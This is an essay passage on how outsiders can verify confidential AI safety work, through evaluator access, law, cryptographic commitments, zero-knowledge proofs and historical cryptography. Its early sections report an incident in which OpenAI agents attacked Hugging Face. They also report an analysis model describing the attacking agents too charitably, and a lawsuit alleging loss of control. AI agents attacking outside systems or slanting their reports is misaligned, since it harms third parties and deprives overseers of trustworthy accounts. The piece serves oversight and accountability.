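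METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But at OpenAI the investigators couldn't run the main model, which the company said it had shut down and also withheld from its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems for data and had to ask for it.

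#### How more time changed the result

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of individual agents' actions, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that this selection was incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records chosen with a simpler and broader search. Some overlapped with the first set, so the final total was about 1,300.

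They also tested whether OpenAI had given them nearly everything. They picked 100 messages at random from a separate archive of messages between the agents, and looked in their records for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Both sets of data came from OpenAI, so the check couldn't rule out a deception that covered both, but it would have revealed a careless selection.

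Stating a limitation in a draft was useful because OpenAI responded with more data and more time. This also helped clear up simple misunderstandings. The investigators had thought one term in the messages was the name of a project stage, and they learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name. A reader of the two-day version could not have noticed the mistake.

#### The limits the investigators declared

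Most of the records were extremely long, and the three investigators couldn't read them in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

The investigators did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about and to describe them too charitably. They saw no sign that it had lied but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

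OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report had contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in this one, and they paraphrased others. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

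The investigators admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows that a reviewer who takes no money can still feel pressure to go easy on a company.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. METR thought the exercise had set an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable. The investigators learned far more than the public could have, but OpenAI decided which questions they could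 answer.

#### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its report on the same day. It ran to 37 pages and the outside report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to confirm its claims, so the outside report was not a check on OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an inquiry into why the safeguards had failed and how to prevent a repeat. Both questions were outside the remit of METR's report. OpenAI said that it had hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, and that METR's and Redwood's work had informed its own analysis. This makes the outside support for OpenAI's account sound broader than it was to readers who don't notice who checked which part.

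They also emphasized different facts about the models. OpenAI stressed that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. METR and Redwood agreed that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but reported that the rest were probably copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some safeguards switched off for the test. They attributed the statement about the prototype's purpose to OpenAI and noted that the company had redacted details of how it trained and used the model. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the prototype had in common with OpenAI's products.

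### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer with a few days or weeks of access may be able to check one argument or reconstruct one incident, but has to know what to ask for. An embedded evaluator is a confidential reviewer from an outside body who works inside an AI company. Because their access is continuing, they may come across problems that nobody thought to mention. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because the banks know their own risks best. Anthropic concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't make them leave.

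On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators this kind of access and roughly the freedom an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By December the two companies had done quite different things.

Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the architecture of the models, because METR also works with other companies and Anthropic fears leaks. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

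Other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started there with a review of one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator known to be in the top tier.

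#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's arrangements started badly. In the autumn it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC, and outsiders can't tell who was right. But Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and evaluators learn little from frightened employees, even when the contract and whistleblower laws allow them to talk.

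On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that might secretly work against their developers, would send six people for four months. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

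The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past records and safety documents |
| Main limits | No customer data, legal advice or, in general, model architecture | OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may talk to | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and any further access |
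| Company's power over the report | Redactions in narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential material, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no published results about internal models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will test at least one internal model but can't publish the results. This restriction could hide the most important findings from the public, because a prototype that OpenAI kept for its own use was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should tell readers what the assessment could not cover.

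Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers might then learn that something was withheld, but not what an employee had said.

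Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. She also thought only two of the four could really talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports.

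Goodfire's independence is harder to assess than the others', because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire to a contractor. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but it is harder to review a company impartially when that company might later buy the reviewer.

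Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote supports its criticism. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but he concluded that it hadn't kept Altman's promise, and on the published terms he is right.

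Anthropic had come much closer, at least with METR. Neither company had yet shown how its programme would handle unfavourable findings. Transluce planned to work for six weeks, from early December into January 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Outsiders will find it hardest to check whether companies ignore the findings, because a company seldom explains what it would have done without them.

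### What the law can compel

A company can end a voluntary review or decline to repeat it. Governments have begun to require some disclosure, but most of the new rules concern a company's procedures and the dangers of its models. They were not designed to show outsiders whether a company's safety research is any good.

| Rule | What it provides | Does it reach unpublished safety research? |
|---|---|---|
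| EU AI Act, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Demands for documents, and evaluations of models | Partly, if the research bears on a model sold in Europe |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans and model reports, risk summaries and incident reports for the state | Mostly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar plans, with incident reports within 72 hours | Mostly not |
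| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Only if auditors need it to do their job |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A voluntary promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Only if the company agrees |

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. It can ask a company for documents and information about a general-purpose AI model. If the answers don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

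Such a request could well cover an unpublished study showing that a model on sale in Europe deceives its users. The Commission would have more trouble obtaining a study of a new way to supervise AI that the company hasn't used in any product, because the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the public would be relying on another confidential reviewer, though one the company didn't choose.

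California's law works mainly by requiring companies to document what they do. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report that includes how far they involved outside evaluators. They also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They may redact trade secrets and certain security information, but they have to describe and explain the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That resembles what METR asked of Anthropic.

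SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company claims that its research shows a model is safe, the state could have a reason to ask for the research. But a company that keeps a promising technique to itself and makes no such claim faces little legal risk under SB 53. New York's law is similar in most respects and puts a new office in the state's financial regulator in charge of overseeing developers.

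Illinois goes further by requiring audits, but if the auditor's job is to check that a company follows its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan can pass easily. The auditor might read unpublished research to see whether the company ran the tests it had promised. Judging whether those were the right tests would take a reviewer more like the experts who read MIRI's papers in 2016.

The White House accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, has no legal force. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators work without uniform rules and with much less power than the companies. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI has cited it as a reason for its embedded assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is also easier for a company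 to keep than Altman's promise, because "an independent external auditor or evaluator" need not have anything like an employee's access.

Lawsuits might let outsiders see more of a company's research than any of these rules do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other, which could include studies that OpenAI never meant to publish. But a judge may seal the documents, and the case concerns harm that has allegedly already happened, so lawsuits are a slow and haphazard way to learn about research.

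### Reading a favourable verdict

When a confidential reviewer approves hidden work, readers should first ask how likely the reviewer was to approve bad work. Suppose a company's safety argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and the reviewer approves 95% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. Approval then raises the chance to about 93%. If the reviewer is so friendly or so short of time that they approve 90% of unsound arguments, approval raises it only to about 81%.

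A company's power to block publication makes a favourable report weaker evidence if the company can quietly try several reviewers. If there is only one reviewer, and that reviewer hasn't softened the report to get it published, a favourable report means the same whether or not the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are three independent reviewers as strict as the one in the first example. An unsound argument then has a 66% chance of winning over at least one of them. If the company publishes a single favourable report and hides the rest, the chance that its argument is sound is about 86% instead of 93%. Companies can prevent this kind of selection by naming their reviewers at the start, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their embedded evaluators, because outsiders will then notice if a report never appears.

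Readers can also check which parts of a verdict depend on hidden evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025 largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities, which METR had measured separately and any customer could investigate. A reader who distrusts METR can therefore still accept much of its argument. The verdict on the Hugging Face attack depends much more on private records, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis without them.

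Even a fully informed reviewer may be wrong about the future. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize test results beyond the specific settings of the tests. METR agreed with a claim about particular models within a stated range of abilities, so its verdict shouldn't reassure anyone about a much stronger successor.

METR's conclusion is also more useful to some outsiders than to others. A regulator who wants to know whether Opus 4 posed a serious risk of sabotage can use it almost directly. A donor or researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic's unpublished alignment research is any good learns much less from it, because METR examined only the parts that supported Anthropic's case about those models and did not judge whether Anthropic had chosen the right problems to study.

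## Proving something about research without publishing it

Reviewers who see unpublished research in confidence can describe it to outsiders, but outsiders then have to trust the reviewers. An organisation can also prove a few narrower things about its unpublished work directly, as astronomers did four centuries ago.

### Anagrams and commitments

In July 1610 Galileo saw what looked like a small companion on each side of Saturn. He wanted credit for the discovery but wasn't ready to reveal it, so he sent Kepler and others an anagram, according to MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars*. The solution was a Latin sentence saying he had observed that the most distant planet had a triple form. If someone else had announced the discovery first, Galileo could have published the solution to show that he already knew.

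After the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens found Saturn's moon Titan in 1655, he used an anagram to protect his claim while he went on observing, according to KNAW's *Huygens and Titan, Saturn’s moon* (2012). In 1656 he published another anagram, which hid his theory that a ring surrounds Saturn. He wasn't yet certain of the theory, according to KNAW's *Huygens’ discovery of a ring around Saturn*, but it was right, and Galileo's two companions were really the ring. Galileo's claim was therefore false, but his anagram still proved when he had made it.

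An anagram can also have more than one solution. Futility Closet's *Lo!* (2008) recounts that Kepler, who expected Mars to have two moons, rearranged Galileo's letters into a greeting to the "children of Mars". Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877. If someone had found them in Galileo's lifetime, Galileo could have adopted Kepler's solution and claimed that discovery as well.

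A cryptographic commitment largely removes this weakness. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a short code. An organisation writes a document, hashes it together with a random string and publishes the code. Later it reveals the document and the string, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check whether the codes match.

A toy hash function shows why the random string is needed. It numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26 and starts a running total at zero. For each letter, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the letter's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009. Suppose an organisation wants to commit to a YES or NO prediction about whether an experiment will work. YES gives 992 and NO gives 449, so if the organisation publishes 992, anyone can hash both words and learn the prediction. If it adds two random letters to YES, it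 might get YESKQ, which gives 165. An outsider who tries every two-letter ending for both words will find two matches for 165, YESKQ and NOQA, and can't tell which one the organisation chose.

But the organisation could also reveal NOQA after the experiment fails, so the toy example has the same fault as Galileo's letters. Modern hash functions produce codes so long that nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code. The random string is also longer. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

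Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found many flaws in widely used software, and more than 99% of them were still unfixed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore described some of the flaws only vaguely and published hashes of the documents that contained the details. They admitted in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the documents, which "could be empty".

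A commitment shows only that a text existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. That would still have helped MIRI's donors. In 2018 Soares said that he had solved a known problem but gave no details, and a commitment would have let him prove later that he had the solution by then. MIRI could have done the same with its estimates of each project's chance of success.

### Registers of commitments

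Astronomers could ignore an anagram if the idea behind it turned out to be wrong, as cs4fn points out. An organisation could plan to ignore its wrong predictions from the start. Suppose it plans ten experiments, each of which will work or fail, which gives 1,024 possible sets of results. It writes a prediction for each set, commits to all 1,024, and later reveals only the one that came true. An outsider who sees only that prediction will think the organisation is very good at forecasting.

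A public register of every commitment would prevent this, provided that outsiders treat any commitment still closed after its deadline as a failure, ignore commitments made elsewhere, and make sure the organisation isn't registering guesses under several names. Someone outside the organisation should run the register. Each new entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that anyone with a recent copy would notice if the operator deleted or changed an old entry.

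Anthropic keeps a similar ledger for software flaws, which contained 7,349 commitments on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). At first each entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds its severity assessments once it has told the software's maker about the flaw, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, it keeps the entry in the ledger and marks it as withdrawn.

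The ledger has two weaknesses as evidence. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or listed it, so outsiders should rely on saved copies of the page instead. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real flaws. That is a good rate, but it can't show how many of the unreviewed candidates were wrong.

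A register of research predictions would also reveal roughly how much an organisation was working on, which Conjecture, for example, would rather hide. An organisation could instead publish a single hash of its list of predictions each year and publish the entire list later.

### Releasing work on a date or after a trigger

A commitment does not oblige the organisation to open it. Delayed release adds a promise to publish on a fixed date, or after an event such as another group finding the same result. Outsiders often can't see when a company's internal embargo begins or ends, but they can notice when a public deadline passes.

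Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. The promise is specific, but Anthropic controls when the 135 days begin. It says human review limits how quickly it can report flaws, so some may go unreported for a long time. A fixed calendar date would avoid this problem but might arrive before anyone had fixed the flaw.

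A promise to publish later is more credible if outsiders can see when its condition has been met. A promise to publish "when the danger has passed" is worth little if the organisation alone decides when that is. In 2018 MIRI could have promised to publish a general account of its new research if it ever abandoned the programme. Outsiders would then have known that the account was due in December 2020, when MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed.

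The promise is stronger still if the organisation can't stop the release. It could publish an encrypted document and split the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. Suppose each person has an independent 5% chance of leaking their part early and a 90% chance of being available and willing on the agreed date. The document then has about a 0.1% chance of coming out early, and there is a 99% chance that at least three people can release it on time.

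The drawback is that the organisation can't change its mind. If a finding turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the key holders may still release it. The organisation could ask them to judge whether a finding is safe to release, but then outsiders would be relying on a small committee of confidential reviewers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about something hidden is true without revealing anything else about the hidden thing. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. She wants to convince him that they are different colours without telling him which is which. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would get 20 rounds in a row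 right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

A company can use the same idea to prove that a particular model wrote a particular reply. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. To produce a reply, the model performs an enormous number of additions and multiplications. The company encodes a record of these in a way that makes a false step cause inconsistencies in many places, so a limited number of random checks would almost certainly find one. A hash of the record determines which checks to make, so the company can't choose convenient ones. A customer can then verify the proof without seeing the weights.

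In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active per token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on a single high-end graphics processor. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

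The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model that FlashProve used. At its average speed, FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the same number of tokens.

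Other researchers have made different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a model's entire reply, including any random choices between words, but the proof isn't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks only a random sample of the computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to claims about training, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured the computing resources needed on ordinary processors. The times below come from different hardware and cover different claims, so they are only a rough guide.

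| Source | Parameters in the model | What the proof covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, on FlashProve | 400 billion | A 1,024-token request | About 9 seconds on average |
| Solberg | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Selected operations on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Song | 0.6 billion | A sample of the work behind one reply | 450 seconds |
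| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |

FlashProve and Sable both prove what a whole-number version of the model would do, but companies normally run models with less predictable decimal arithmetic, which can lead to different words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from a conventionally run model with the whole-number version, and none matched its top choice at every position. Song designed FlashProve-Next for models as companies actually run them, but at its default settings a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

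For safety research, a company could commit to a model and a secret set of questions, then prove what score the model got. Solberg reports a price of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A test with 10,000 such requests would therefore cost $640, and it would take one graphics processor about 11 days. Outside evaluators could also use such proofs to confirm that the public was getting the model they had tested. But UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to use FlashProve.

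Even a valid proof would show only that the company calculated the score correctly. For example, the lie detector that had learned to measure sentence length might score 95% on its inventors' hidden test set, and they could prove this in zero knowledge. The detector still wouldn't detect lies, and nobody outside could examine the test set to find out why.

### Secure test environments

A secure computing environment lets two parties run a program on their combined secrets without showing them to each other. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about biological weapons, and a company has an unreleased model. The evaluator doesn't want the company to train on the questions, and the company doesn't want to hand over the model. They agree on a program that asks the questions, grades the answers and reports one score.

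The machine's processor loads the program, hashes it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. Both parties check that the hash matches the program they agreed on, then send their encrypted secrets to the machine. The processor protects the data while the program runs, and the parties receive only the score.

Both parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song notes that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets indirectly, such as from timing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect one of its main AI processors against sophisticated physical attacks. That matters because the company under evaluation may own the building where the machine sits. The company could also load a safer model than the one it uses, so the evaluator would need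 a commitment to the weights and some way to link that commitment to the model in use.

A secure environment could also help outsiders account for selective publication. A regulator's program could read a company's whole archive of safety studies and report only how many studies the company had completed and how many had adverse results. Outsiders would then have the total they currently lack, provided the archive was complete.

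Much of this work is still at an early stage. In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a scheme in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine that has started up with the expected software, but they called it "just a sketch". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Cankaya at MIRI, describes a draft system that rival countries could use to check each other's AI computing without seeing everything it does. The system isn't intended for checking MIRI's own unpublished research.

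### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an outsider can check whether a result is sound without trusting its author or even understanding the argument. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, including those a human author would normally skip. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel does the final checking. Other people have written their own kernels. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, names three of them in *Lean* (2026) and explains that when two kernels disagree, they expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

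The proof checker Lean would have rejected the misused inequality in MIRI's forecasting paper. Writing a proof in enough detail for Lean to check used to take too long for most research, but AI is changing that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. People had expected this to take years.

The computer checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, so a person still has to read the definitions and assumptions. In another project, an AI system rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, but a program that never made any file smaller could satisfy the same theorem. Rahul Dalal was similarly cautious about his company's new cryptographic method. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, he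 found strong evidence that the theorems followed from their assumptions, but didn't consider this a substitute for peer review.

FlashProve also depends on Lean. Its developers used Lean to prove that the method is sound, but they don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system, so a person has to compare them.

A proof can also be correct but unimportant. When Claude proved a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, it also produced a version that a computer could check. Anthropic still asked two outside experts to examine the paper, and said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a major unsolved problem about the function. In 2016, reviewers of MIRI's theorem-proving paper also had to ask whether its results were important. Most current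 safety research consists of experiments, which Lean can't check.

An outsider normally needs the whole proof to check it. An organisation that wanted to hide its method could run the proof checker in a secure environment, or prove in zero knowledge that the checker had accepted the proof, and publish only the theorem. This wouldn't help if the theorem itself were dangerous.

### What each method can show

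Anthropic has used or worked on all of these methods, mostly for software flaws, mathematics and proving which model wrote a reply. No safety organisation seems to have publicly used any of them to support claims about unpublished alignment research.

| Method | Effort | Soundness | Importance | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Some evidence once opened | No | No | Anthropic, for software flaws |
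| Register of commitments | Some evidence once opened | A track record, once enough entries are open | No | Anthropic, for software flaws it reports or plans to report |
| Delayed release | After release | After release | After release | Anthropic, for software flaws |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Computing work, but not staff time | Only that a calculation was correct | No | Anthropic's prototype, with no plans to adopt it |
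| Secure test environment | Little | Results of an agreed test | Only if the test is relevant | An early design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs |
| Machine-checked proof | Some | Yes, for mathematics | No | Anthropic, for published mathematics and FlashProve |

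## What secret research in cryptography shows

In cryptography, too, outsiders have long tried to judge secret research. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on ciphers and published almost none of it. A public research community then formed and had to guess what government researchers knew. Declassified papers, leaks and independent discoveries later showed which guesses were right. AI safety has no comparable record, because most of its secret research is recent and has not been disclosed.

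These cases involve two agencies, GCHQ in Britain and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States. Both protect their own government's messages and try to read other people's.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it.

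RSA, the best-known method, can be illustrated with small numbers. The recipient multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a secret number, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into its primes can work out the secret number. Nobody has a practical way to split a product hundreds of digits long on today's computers.

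Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA in 1977. Researchers at GCHQ had already done similar work in secret, but for twenty years outsiders believed that the Stanford and MIT researchers were first. James Ellis had proposed the idea by 1970, Clifford Cocks had found a variant of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson had described Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key in 1974. In December 1997 GCHQ put online the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Schneier (1998) noted in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis died a few days before the release.

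GCHQ had not even claimed to have a secret, so outsiders had nothing to judge, and the agency's routine silence was no evidence either way. The cryptographer Matt Blaze was among those surprised. In his email about the release, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze (1997) recalled hearing people from the intelligence world say "non-secret encryption", which turned out to be GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography.

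GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography was real, correct and very important. Its dates are less certain, because the main evidence for them is GCHQ's own papers. Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim, but an online copy of *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) directs readers to doubts from the security researcher Ross Anderson. Publishing an anagram of the discovery in 1973, as Galileo did with his own discoveries, could have settled the dates.

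GCHQ also seems to have been slow to use its discoveries. In December 1977 Ellis wrote internally that his colleagues were considering applications, but that many feared impostors would make the method unusable. By then Diffie had helped introduce digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, as the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* explains. Outsiders had taken two to six years to rediscover each part of GCHQ's work, but they already had at least part of the answer to a problem that still worried many of Ellis's colleagues.

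### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. Few people responded, so it asked again in 1974, and IBM sent in the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA advised both IBM and the bureau.

Outsiders could read the entire DES cipher, but IBM wouldn't explain how it had chosen the numbers in the cipher's lookup tables, called S-boxes. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, eight S-boxes each turn six bits into four. Everything else in DES is linear arithmetic, which an attacker could easily undo, so the cipher's security depends on the numbers in the S-boxes.

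Many people suspected that DES had a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let NSA read messages encrypted with it. Experts at a workshop in September 1977 concluded that DES was sound, but some complained that they couldn't assess it fully without the design criteria. IBM replied that NSA had asked it not to discuss some of the test results.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then investigated in secret and released a short public summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). The committee found that NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. This finding did little to calm the critics.

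#### The attack that IBM already knew

Evidence from outside the government changed people's minds. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking many ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way.

DES mixes in the key with an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the messages 1010 and 0110 differ in their first two bits. Mixing each with the key 0011 gives 1001 and 0101, which still differ in only the first two bits. Any other key would also leave the difference unchanged, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key until the difference reaches an S-box. If an S-box often turns the same input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can guess the difference's path through the whole cipher and eventually deduce the key.

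Coppersmith (1994), who had worked on the S-boxes at IBM, finally published the DES design criteria in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. One criterion limited how predictable each S-box could be. Any input difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and at most eight of them could give the same output difference, so an attacker's guess at one S-box's output difference would be right at most a quarter of the time.

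Other criteria made the difference spread, so that it passed through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes a round. The attack has to get through about 12 rounds, and therefore about 19 S-boxes. If the S-boxes behave independently, the attacker's whole guess is right for at most one pair in about 275 billion. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

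Coppersmith was defending his own work, but the Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard* notes that the S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random ones would have. That was clear before he published anything. The suspicion of a trapdoor was wrong. IBM kept silent because describing the criteria would have revealed a powerful attack that other countries could use, but an outsider in 1977 could not have distinguished this silence from an attempt to hide a trapdoor.

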